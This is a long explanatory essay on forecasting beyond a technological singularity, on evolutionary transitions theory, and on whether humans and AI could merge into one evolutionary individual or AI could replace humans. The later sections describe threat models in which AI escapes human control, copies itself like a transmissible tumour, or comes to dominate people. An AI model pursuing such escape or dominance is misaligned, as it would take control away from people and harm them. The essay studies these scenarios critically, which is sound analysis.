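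The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make park benches both benefit from more energy and computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Similarly, chess players with different plans all try to keep their pieces mobile. Omohundro's argument therefore allows some predictions about a system whose final goal is unknown, but only if the system pursues long-term goals consistently.

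Hanson used economics to reason about growth after a singularity, but his estimates of when it might begin changed. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) treated explosive growth as a question about investment. In the slow mode we know, people's impatience limits growth, because they save instead of spending only if the return is high enough. If technology offers high enough returns, saving becomes so attractive that only the world's total wealth limits investment, and growth becomes very fast. Hanson estimated from past trends that this switch might come in about a century and a half. Two years later, he suggested from his sequence of growth modes that a faster mode could well arrive within a century.

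Robin Hanson's most detailed attempt to describe such a future is *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world in which computers run copies of human brains. Copying a mind costs little, so employers copy the best workers again and again. Competition among the copies then drives wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. The book covers cities, work and retirement in similar detail, and Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month.

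Hanson's method works because emulated minds have human psychology, so economists already know roughly what they want. Vinge would call them "weakly superhuman", meaning they think like us but faster. He thought the real difficulty lay in predicting minds that differ from ours in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of ordinary time, and says little about what follows. His book therefore covers the period for which the horizon argument is weakest.

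Selection can let us predict behaviour without knowing anyone's goals. Hanson argued in another 1998 paper that if many groups race to colonise space, the groups at the frontier will be those that put most of their resources into moving fast. This could hold even if nearly everyone would rather travel slowly, because slower groups fall behind. But the argument needs many competitors, so it would not apply if a single power controlled expansion.

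### How unknowable did Vinge think it was?

Vinge compared our view of superhuman minds to a goldfish's view of us. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans have general language and a science of minds, so he argued that we may already have passed the only threshold that matters for understanding greater minds. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as usual, and saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

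In the discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney asked what insects can predict about people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is crude but often correct. We might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. But those predictions might not keep us safe, just as avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from someone who ploughs up its meadow.

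Vinge admitted in his reply that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still leaned towards the strong view but defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to take seriously the idea of a mind with extraordinarily good intuition whose conscious part is no deeper than ours. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted the milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improvement. Vinge's radical claim was that such a change could take only a few years. With the word "unknowable" dropped, the remaining disagreement was about speed, which depends on whether machines can set off runaway improvement.

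Vinge had never behaved as if the future were unknowable. In the same 1993 essay that described the opaque wall, he expected superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying speeds and to copy and merge parts of themselves. In a 1996 piece attached to his reply, he called the world after superhuman machines "beyond human knowing" in a sense, but then described a worldwide network of billions of nodes in which the losers of a competition live on as contributors. He introduced this as one possible flavour of unknowability, with a joke at his own expense.

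Other writers did much the same. Yudkowsky's early web page *Singularity Analysis* offers "educated guesses" about life after Vinge's singularity. His 2008 debate with Hanson about the future of AI became a book of more than 700 pages.

Vinge defended his work by saying that he wrote scenarios, not forecasts. His scenarios contradicted one another, as scenarios usually do, and were meant to show which signs to look for. One sign that has held up well, which he suggested in 1998, was whether the builders of very large systems gave up deterministic engineering for something closer to biology. If they did, he thought, biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later. Deep learning, in which engineers train a network instead of writing out its rules, took off in 2012. But this forecast was about the approach to superintelligence, so it tells us less about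 whether anyone can predict what comes after it.

### Planning without a forecast

Believing that the future is unknowable beyond some point can become an excuse for not planning. Hanson complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain date, and that some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge replied that he liked such speculation himself, and that if the transition were slow, it would be "a matter of life and death".

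Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, argued that preparing well for the future requires a foundation of knowledge and a capacity to learn rather than prediction. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* calls it misguided to give up prediction altogether. Learning from experience helps only if past lessons will apply to future situations, and that is itself a prediction.

The horizon can equally be a reason for caution. Transpolitica imagines a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everyone has reason to act now because they know what a nuclear bomb does. The example therefore gives no support to someone who claims to know neither the details of the future nor its general outcome.

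Sam Altman has argued for limiting superintelligence because people could lose the ability to predict the future. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said he wanted the limits so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people can't understand may also be harder to control.

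Altman's horizon, much like the one in Bostrom's e-mail, is a gap between two kinds of mind, and a company can keep it from widening by holding back the machines. Altman said the limit need not last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter, which would narrow the gap. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the limits can also rise with confidence in safety measures. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if outsiders do.

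The chess case also raises the possibility that people could foresee the results of a much smarter system whose goals they know, but not those of a less capable one that hides its goals. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale and doesn't show what the model will try to do. Researchers could test their foresight more directly by writing down how they expect a new model to behave in a range of situations before running it, then scoring their predictions. If their scores fell from one model to the next, they would be losing the ability Altman wants to protect.

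Altman still makes confident forecasts about the long run. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need shared limits* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the order of coming inventions will probably be very unpredictable but the trend "seems certain". He couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, yet he expected that in 20 or 30 years the common cold would be a memory and people would be amazed at how bad life is now. These views could be consistent, since someone watching a game can be surer of the result than of the next move. But the long-run forecast assumes that AI will be working for people, and in the same interview he was not highly confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for them. His optimistic forecast therefore depends on solving the problem he wants limits to address.

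He has also been inconsistent about where the horizon is. He said in June 2025 that we were past it, in July 2026 that we were in the singularity, and by December that we were "on the eve" of it. A horizon that one person places so differently within eighteen months is of little use for deciding when to stop.

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore reports. Two weeks is a short time to study a model that may be smarter than its makers in many ways. But the rule lets people observe what a model does before it helps to shape the next one, without having to predict it first.

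## What makes a change an evolutionary transition?

Vinge thought that biological terms might come to suit the most powerful computer systems. The most ambitious term that writers on technology have borrowed from biology is "evolutionary transition", which describes changes such as single cells joining into bodies. Someone who applies the term to AI is making a claim about what people may become part of, not about how fast machines improve.

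### Eight events and two ideas

The theory comes from John Maynard Smith, a British biologist who brought game theory into the study of evolution, and his Hungarian colleague Eörs Szathmáry. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, start from a puzzle. No theory says that living things should become more complex over time, and yet animals and plants are more complex than single cells. Their answer was that a few unusual events had produced the increase. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, list the eight that the two men identified:

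1. Molecules that copied themselves came together inside compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over the storage of information from RNA, and proteins took over the work of driving chemical reactions.
4. Simple cells like bacteria gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus.
5. Organisms that had cloned themselves began to reproduce sexually.
6. Single cells gave rise to bodies with many kinds of cell.
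7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members don't breed, as in ants.
8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

The list combines two ideas. One is that units that could once reproduce independently can now reproduce only as parts of a larger unit, as with genes in a chromosome or cells in a body. The other is that life acquired a new way of passing on information, such as DNA or language. The biologist David Queller joked that the theory was really two books, one about cooperation and one about inheritance. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) repeats the joke and defends the combination as "a feature rather than a bug".

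Others keep only the first idea. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions. The members must depend on the group so completely that they can't reproduce outside it, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism. This excludes the genetic code, sex and language, however important they were. The table shows how West and colleagues classify some groups.

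| Group | Do members need the group to reproduce? | Is conflict inside it negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

Slime moulds are amoebas that live alone for many generations and gather into a many-celled stalk only in hard times. They cooperate, and sometimes die for one another, but they have not become one individual.

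### How a group becomes an individual

The process starts with cooperation. An organism that helps others bears a cost, so natural selection should remove it unless the benefits somehow return to it or its relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition for relatives as

r × B > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the recipient gains and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more satisfies the rule, because half of three is more than one. Partners from different species need another way to make cooperation pay. Bean plants, for example, give more resources to the root bacteria that help them most.

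The next step is division of labour, which is beneficial when putting more effort into one task raises output more than proportionally. In some photosynthetic bacteria that live in chains, most cells use sunlight to make sugar while a few capture nitrogen. One cell would do both badly, because photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen.

Then the group has to deal with cheats, members that benefit from cooperation without helping. Suppose there are two groups of 100 cells, and p is the share of cooperators in a group. Every cell leaves 5p descendants thanks to the cooperators around it, and cheats leave one more because they put no effort into helping.

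| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Descendants per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Descendants per cheat | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 320 of 420 (76%) | 20 of 180 (11%) | 340 of 600 (57%) |

Cheats become more common within each group, but cooperators become more common in the population as a whole, because the group with fewer cheats leaves more than twice as many descendants. Selection within groups is therefore working in the opposite direction to selection between groups.

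The cooperators' success doesn't last if the groups simply keep growing. Their overall share peaks at about 64% in the third generation and then falls, because by then nearly all the cells belong to group A, where cheats are still gaining. If every new group instead grows from a single cell, each group consists entirely of cooperators, who leave five descendants each, or entirely of cheats, who have nobody to exploit and leave one each. A cheat can still arise by mutation, as a cancer cell does, but it usually dies with the body.

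This fits what biologists find in nature. According to West and colleagues, permanent many-celled life has evolved only in lineages where daughter cells stick together after dividing, so that the whole body is a clone. Permanent insect colonies have evolved only where a female mated with one male for life (or reproduced without sex). Her offspring were then as closely related to their full siblings as to their own young, so they lost nothing by raising siblings instead. Policing also helps in some species. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs, so hardly any worker gains by trying to breed. In *Melipona* bees, by contrast, 5% to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony needs.

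After that, members lose the ability to reproduce alone. In the more specialised termites, a queen cannot rear her young without workers, and the workers cannot have young. Biologists know least about this step. Specialisation probably explains much of it, but chance plays a part too. A small population of bacteria inside a host can lose useful genes by accident, and if the host takes over the function of those genes, neither partner can leave.

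Finally, selection acts on the whole. A body succeeds by producing more bodies, and a liver cell can contribute to that even if it leaves no descendants beyond its own body. Biologists often say that the fitness of the body has "decoupled" from the fitness of its cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) argues that this metaphor is misleading. A lineage of cells that builds more bodies also leaves more cells over the same long period, so the two measures of fitness can't diverge. The transition instead changes which traits help a cell lineage succeed.

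### Relatives and strangers

Queller divided the transitions into two types. In a *fraternal* transition, relatives join or stay together, as cells did in the first animals. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that the first advantage is size, because a large clump can do things a single cell can't. Specialised roles come later. In an *egalitarian* transition, partners of different kinds join, and each contributes something the other lacks. The complex cell began when one simple cell took in another of a different kind, whose descendants, the mitochondria, now supply most of the complex cell's energy.

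Fraternal and egalitarian groups limit conflict between their members in different ways. Members of a fraternal group can give up breeding altogether, because their relatives pass on the same genes. In an egalitarian group, all the partners have to keep reproducing. Szathmáry gives the example of lichens, which combine a fungus and an alga. A fungal cell can never produce an alga, so the group holds together only if neither partner reproduces at the other's expense. The surest way to achieve this is for the partners to pass to the next generation together. For example, bacteria that an aphid inherits from its mother can multiply in the long run only by helping aphids to have more young.

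People and machines share no ancestors, so any union between them would have to be egalitarian.

### Is the list a list of one thing?

In 2016 the philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell argued that the theory of major evolutionary transitions grouped together different types of event and left out others that mattered just as much. For example, photosynthetic bacteria began adding oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, and large animals could hardly have evolved without that oxygen. The theory doesn't count this as a transition because it created no new kind of individual and no new form of inheritance. O'Malley and Powell wanted a theory of major events in which energy and chemistry were central.

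Matthew Herron, a biologist, agreed that the list lacked unity but drew the opposite conclusion. In *What are the major transitions?* (2021), he recommends narrowing the theory to events that produced new individuals. According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, that definition leaves about four uncontroversial cases: the first cells, complex cells, many-celled bodies and insect-style colonies. Human societies do not qualify because, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out, their members have not merged into a higher-level individual.

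Szathmáry took a middle course in 2015. He removed sex from the list because mating pairs don't produce new mating pairs the way bodies produce new bodies. He made the origin of chromosomes part of the origin of cells, and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis and descend from free-living bacteria. His revised list has seven transitions and still ends with human language.

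Herron's definition seems better for testing new cases, because a case can clearly fail to meet its conditions. But the definition picks out a particular kind of event, and nothing in it makes such an event more important than the arrival of oxygen. A writer who adopts this narrow definition from biology therefore can't assume that a "major" transition is a momentous one.

A list that begins with molecules and ends with people can also be misread as a ladder of progress. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms persist alongside complex ones, and bacteria still dominate the planet. Average complexity could also rise by chance, because life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, leaving random changes more room to increase complexity than to reduce it.

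Hindsight also affects which transitions count as major. About 60 million years ago, an ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as an ancestor of plants had done long before. Szathmáry classes this as a "limited" transition because *Paulinella* has not diversified nearly as much as plants have. He accepts that nobody can tell a major transition from a limited one while it is happening. But he thinks observers could recognise the start of one, and writes that a population whose independent units join, benefit from each other's functions and acquire a new form of inheritance is "definitely on its way". This is too confident, because units can join without going any further. Amoebas and other cells have evolved the habit of gathering into groups several times, and none of these lineages became permanently multicellular.

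### Are human societies partway there?

In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans were stalled partway through a transition from individual to group. People depend on each other for almost everything, but they still have their own children and can move from one society to another. Waring and Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* summarises his reasons for thinking they were stalled. Migration mixes genes between groups, which leaves few genetic differences between them for selection to act on. Trade makes groups depend on one another, which also weakens selection between them. Szathmáry similarly considers human groups "too transitory" for a purely biological transition, though he thinks there has been one if culture counts.

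Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, researchers at the University of Maine, reply that genes are the wrong place to look. They think culture is replacing genes as the main way in which people inherit useful information, and that this change is driving the other one, from individual to group. They use the breeder's equation, with which animal breeders predict how a trait will change:

change per year = h² × S / G

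Here h² is the share of the variation that the next generation inherits, S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and G is the length of a generation in years. If S is 1, a genetic trait with an h² of 0.5 and a generation of 25 years changes by 0.02 a year. With the same S, a cultural trait that people copy much less faithfully, with an h² of 0.1, changes by 0.1 a year if they can learn it and teach it within a year, which is five times as fast.

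The argument that culture adapts faster than genes is convincing. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the example of eyeglasses, which correct poor sight long before natural selection could. Glasses and caesarean sections also let people with traits that selection would once have removed survive and have children, so later generations depend more on opticians and hospitals. Waring and Wood add that most cultural solutions need organised groups, and that groups with better solutions tend to displace or absorb others.

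They propose two measures of how far the transition has gone: the share of people's traits that culture explains, compared with genes, and the share of the differences in survival and reproduction that depends on which group people belong to. Each would approach 1 as the transition neared completion. They estimate that humanity has recently entered the last of three stages but is still a long way from the end. They base this estimate on examples rather than measured values, and they acknowledge that genes still have an overwhelmingly large influence on human traits.

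A deeper problem with the second measure is that it can reach its maximum without any group becoming more of an individual. If a volcano kills everyone on one island and nobody on the next, which island people lived on explains all the differences in survival. Waring similarly asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more for your life outcomes. The country may well matter more, but a good life isn't the same as many descendants, and people in rich countries generally have fewer children. Rich countries do attract migrants and imitators, but this makes them grow rather than reproduce.

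The biologist Daniel McShea considers this difference decisive. Nejad Kourki (2025) sets out and builds on his argument in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*. A stand of aspen trees can take over a hillside by spreading, and a microbe can outlast its rivals by lying dormant. Natural selection favours both, but neither process is good at building complicated organs. Building them takes large numbers of slightly different offspring, so that selection can act on many variations at once. Societies occasionally reproduce, as when Greek cities founded colonies, but they mostly spread or survive. On this view, they have reproduced far too little for selection to turn them into organisms.

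McShea had three other reasons for doubt. A cell belongs to one body, but a person can belong to a family, a company and a church whose memberships only partly overlap. A baker can retrain as a nurse, whereas specialised cells seldom change their type. Cells in a body also have fewer working parts than cells that live alone, but there is little sign that people have become simpler. McShea called his judgements impressionistic because nobody has collected figures on how often societies reproduce, grow and die.

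Dinah Davison and Richard Michod try to save the idea by applying it to groups of traditions rather than groups of people. To hunt large animals, for example, early humans needed traditions for making tools, finding prey and cutting up meat, each of little use without the rest. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. The philosopher Kim Sterelny finds a similar difficulty with groups of foragers. Bands of a few dozen people exchange members too freely to stay different from one another, while the larger groups that share a language don't act together.

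The critics have the better case against the claim that societies are becoming individuals in the biologists' sense. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) edited a collection of papers mostly in favour of the idea, but in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* they describe the field as largely speculative. The critics have not shown, however, that nothing important has happened. Language and writing changed how people inherit information, and changes of that kind were one of the two ideas in the original theory.

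The choice of definition affects what people expect from government. In *Human societal development* (2023), Yohay Carmel looks for signs of a transition in how large societies are, how specialised their members are and how much those members depend on the whole. Carmel predicts that if a transition is under way, societies will exert more and more control over their members, as bodies do over cells. Nejad Kourki responds by citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were large and complex without much control from above. If they are right, central control is a political choice, and comparing societies to bodies makes it seem inevitable.

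### Digital information and the looser uses of "evolution"

In 2016 the biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and the communication researcher Martin Hilbert proposed that digital information was producing a transition comparable to the earlier ones. Digital information spreads through near-perfect copying, it recombines almost without limit, and some versions get copied more than others. They estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, roughly 500 times what it would take to record every living person's genome. Digital storage was growing by 30% to 38% a year, and at the higher rate it would match the information in the DNA of all the cells on Earth in about 110 years.

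The comparison of quantities is striking but proves little. The totals count an oak tree's genome once for every cell in the tree, and a film once for every copy on a disk. The comparison also relies on extending an exponential curve for more than a century, which is risky. And we can't tell from the amount of information a system stores whether anything inherits it.

Their argument about copying is better. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which only a few types can be passed on, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types far outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. A 25-byte file has exactly as many, so digital information qualifies as unlimited, but so does a line of handwriting. If digital storage is a transition because it can hold and copy any message, then writing was one five thousand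 years ago, and computers made storing and copying messages faster, cheaper and more accurate.

Software is new in that it can act on the information it contains. A computer virus causes its own copying, which is much closer to biological inheritance than somebody backing up a tax record. AI models are somewhere in between. Companies keep the designs that work and drop the others, as plant breeders do, so there is variation and selection, but a model doesn't normally produce its successor without people.

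Writers often use "evolution" in its everyday sense of any gradual change, as in the evolution of the car. In biology it usually requires variation, inheritance and selection, and a transition in individuality also requires a change in the units that reproduce. Evidence of gradual change is easy to find, but it doesn't establish evolution in the biological sense or a transition in individuality. Computer chips, for example, improved exponentially for decades without reproducing. Conversely, the amoeba *Paulinella* went through a real, if limited, transition with no known acceleration.

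Kurzweil's chart of milestones mixes the senses of "transition" by putting the origin of life and the personal computer on the same line. Carmel's history of societies also stretches the word. It includes six transitions in 12,000 years, after eight in about three and a half billion. The six run from the first farming settlements through cities, kingdoms and empires to, more tentatively, a single global network. The word is far more likely to have changed meaning than evolution is to have sped up beyond anything in the history of life. People in a kingdom conquered by an empire can still reproduce independently.

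Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, uses evolution in another way, as a source of ideas for designing AI that can learn new things without losing what it already knows. This is a reasonable use of biology. The resulting systems would be better machines and might well speed up technology, but they would not be new evolutionary individuals.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes between the two ideas in the original theory. The way people store and transmit information may already be changing, but for a new individual to form, natural selection would also have to act on people and machines as a unit. According to Carmel and colleagues' summary of Rainey's argument, this would require children to inherit the interactions with AI that affect people's survival and reproduction.

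## Would humans and AI merge into one evolutionary individual, or would AI replace us?

Biologists who apply evolutionary theory to AI have predicted two futures. In one, people and AI become parts of a new individual, much as two microbes became parts of the complex cell. In the other, AI systems form a separate population that competes with people and replaces them. Unlike a merger, replacement could happen even if natural selection acted only on AI.

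### How a law could create a new individual

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has done much to develop the idea of a merger. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he began by asking how groups first become individuals. Natural selection can improve the way groups reproduce only once they already reproduce, so something else has to start the process. Rainey thinks the environment can do this, and calls it ecological scaffolding.

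He imagines microbes in a pond where reeds stand apart from each other. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and dies. A cell from another mat then drifts to the bare reed and starts a new mat that resembles the one it came from. The spacing of the reeds is enough to make mats vary, reproduce and inherit traits, even though no cell has evolved to do anything for a mat.

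Rainey also describes an experiment with a red and a green strain of bacteria, mixed in 60 wells. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the mixtures and used two small samples from each of the others to start new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal parts red and green, both strains survived. Selection on pairs can therefore overcome competition between the partners, at least while someone keeps imposing it.

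For people, the scaffold could be a law. Many children already get their parents' old phones, with the apps and data still on them. Suppose a law required everyone to have an AI assistant, and parents to copy its contents to an assistant for each child. If members of one family have three children each because their assistant encourages it, members of another have one each, and each child's assistant is copied from only one parent, then the third generation, after about 75 years, will have 27 copies of the first family's assistant and one of the second's. Natural selection would then act on the person and assistant together, because the assistant can spread only through children and the number of children depends on the assistant.

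In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". He worried that a government or religious group could alter what parents passed on and so shape people's behaviour for generations. He considered a human version of the beehive, with one woman doing all the breeding, horrific but infinitely remote.

He also considered the objection that people depended on tools long before AI, so a hammer should qualify too. He answered that AI learns from its users and responds to them immediately, which a hammer can't do. This explains why people and AI might adapt to each other quickly, but cattle are a harder case than hammers. Cattle respond to people, vary, reproduce and pass from parents to children in herding families, and some herding peoples even evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Yet nobody regards a herder and a cow as one individual, partly because families can buy and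 sell cattle, so the two lines of descent don't stay together.

### Three routes to a merger

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, extended the idea to the whole world in an opinion piece in the journal PNAS. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the piece's opening, which imagines an AI spread throughout society that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The AI would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supplied the bodies, energy and reproduction.

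Natural selection cannot act on a single global system, because it has no competitors. Bownds suggests that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI, which would provide several candidates for selection. But critics of the idea that societies are becoming organisms have pointed out that cultures rarely have offspring.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out more carefully what a merger would require. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from inside the lineage it joins, as AI does because people made it. The complex cell, by contrast, formed from two separate lines of microbes. Rainey distinguishes three routes, and the table shows whether the human-AI pair would meet the conditions for natural selection on each.

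| Route | Does the pair vary? | Does the pair reproduce? | Does the pair pass on its traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI that does not reproduce | Yes, because people use it differently | No, only the people do | No |
| AI lineages that reproduce | Yes | Only if the partners' descendants stay together | Only if the partners' descendants stay together |
| AI handed from parents to children | Yes | Yes, whenever a child gets a copy | Yes, as far as the copy is faithful |

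Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the description of lasting AI. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, so the systems change without having offspring. They can still affect which people do well, as farming once did. A person and an AI system would come closer to being one evolutionary individual if institutions let people have children only when paired with a particular system, but the pair itself still wouldn't reproduce.

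AI lineages that copied themselves could become partners of people, as bacteria became partners of aphids. Rainey expects the usual problems of such partnerships, including conflicts of interest and the need to punish or avoid bad partners. Another problem is that an AI able to copy itself to any server would have little need to stay with one family, whereas bacteria inside an aphid have far fewer places to go.

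The law that Rainey imagined in 2023 is an example of the remaining route, which he considers the clearest candidate. This route requires a dependable rule that gives each child an AI shaped by the parents' use, but it doesn't require anyone to build AI into human cells.

Rainey now calls the analysis speculative, a more cautious judgement than he made in 2023. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, he says the purpose of the analysis is to ask when AI is a tool, when it is a partner and when it might be part of something new.

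### Firms with offspring

Firms might become evolutionary units more easily than families could. Firms vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. A haulage company that expands to another city has to rebuild much of what made it successful, because its experienced staff carry a lot of it in their heads.

Suppose the company instead stores its routines in an AI system, including how it plans routes, trains drivers and decides whom to promote. The process could then go like this:

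1. The owners copy the system to a new company in another city.
2. The system recruits local drivers and trains them in the parent company's methods.
3. The new company resembles its parent, including any peculiarities in how it treats its staff.
4. Types of company that found successful copies more often become more common.

Suppose one type of company founds a copy of itself every five years and another every ten, and none of them fail. After thirty years, one company of the faster type has become 64 and one of the slower type has become 8. This would happen even if the slower type paid better wages and made better use of its drivers.

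Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. Fast-food chains already do something similar with manuals and standard training, so part of this process predates AI. But an AI could also interview applicants and detect when a branch has started to do things differently, which a manual can't do.

The example supports a merger less well than Rainey suggests. The new company gets its AI from its parent but its drivers from the local labour market. The drivers are like the twigs in a bird's nest. A bird builds a nest like its parents' but collects new twigs for it. The drivers can also change jobs, and they have children whether or not the company founds another. Selection could shape the company for decades without making its staff part of a new individual in the biologists' sense. But a company that evolves to favour compliance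 could be unpleasant for its staff long before they became part of such an individual.

### The nucleus and the mitochondrion

Rainey's warning about the possible harms of merging draws on the origin of the complex cell, when an archaeon, a microbe from a different branch of life than bacteria, formed a partnership with a bacterium. In a short viewpoint article, Rainey (2023) explained that biologists can trace both partners because genes in the nucleus resemble those of living archaea and genes in the mitochondria resemble those of living bacteria.

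The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and supplies energy. Rainey argues that people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Once selection acts on the whole, it favours whatever arrangement works best for the whole, regardless of where the parts came from.

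This comparison shows that a merger can be very unequal, but not which side people would be on. When the ancestors of plants took in photosynthetic bacteria, and when the amoeba *Paulinella* did so much later, the bacteria became subordinate to their hosts. So did the ancestor of the mitochondrion. If people are the host and AI is the newcomer, these cases suggest that people would keep control. Rainey's better argument is that control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate information and reproduction, which could be AI.

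Under the law he imagined, AI would start in the weaker position, because people could manage without their assistants at first, but the assistants could reach the next generation only through people. The danger would come later, if people lost skills they had left to AI for several generations.

A release from idw, a German science news service, about the 2025 article takes a gentler view of this loss of independence. It points out that many of life's great transitions involved such a loss and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But stability benefits the whole, and a person, unlike a liver cell, can mind being a part of it. The two evolutionary biologists think the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

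### Why the pair might not stay together

AI systems change far faster than human generations turn over. This alone doesn't rule out a merger, because the bacteria in an aphid also go through many generations during the aphid's life. But those bacteria descend from the ones the aphid got from its mother, whereas a company can replace a family's AI assistant with a new one.

If a company releases a new version of a child's AI every six months, there will be 50 versions in a human generation of 25 years. If each version keeps 90% of what the family taught the previous one, about half a per cent of the original teaching is left when the child grows up. If each keeps 99%, about 60% is left. The parents' influence on the child's AI therefore depends mainly on how the company handles updates.

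Updates also make families more alike. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers share improvements freely across lineages, which mixes the lineages together and weakens natural selection. If everyone gets the same new model on the same day, most of the differences between human-AI pairs disappear, and selection on pairs has little variation to act on.

Design can change AI even faster. A company that doesn't like how its assistant behaves can change it next week, while selection among families would take decades to have a similar effect. Rainey accepts that the boundary between evolution and design would remain blurred.

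It is also hard to decide when an AI system has reproduced. A company might run ten thousand copies of a model during the day and two thousand at night. It seems more natural to describe this as one system growing and shrinking than as eight thousand deaths every evening. An aspen stand that spreads over a hillside raises the same difficulty. We need a definite answer to judge whether humans and AI could merge, because Rainey's conditions refer to parents and offspring. The argument for replacement relies on a looser standard of reproduction.

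### From Samuel Butler to Dan Hendrycks

Part of a lineage can also escape from it. Tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have evolved the ability to spread from one animal to another. Rainey points out that these tumour cells form their own lineages, which natural selection shapes and which live at the expense of the kind of animal they came from. AI that escaped human control and copied itself would be in a similar position.

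People have feared something like this for almost as long as they have known about natural selection. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*. Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler was predicting domination rather than extinction, since horses and dogs have survived under human control. He ended by calling for war to the death against the machines, though it is unclear how serious he was.

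The roboticist Hans Moravec expected much the same in *Mind Children* (1988) but welcomed it. He thought intelligent machines would inherit our culture instead of our genes and develop far beyond us. They would support us for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while we faded away.

Boudry and Friederich note that many predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards perfection, which would make machines the natural next step. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, made a better argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's usual conditions for evolution by natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and selection.

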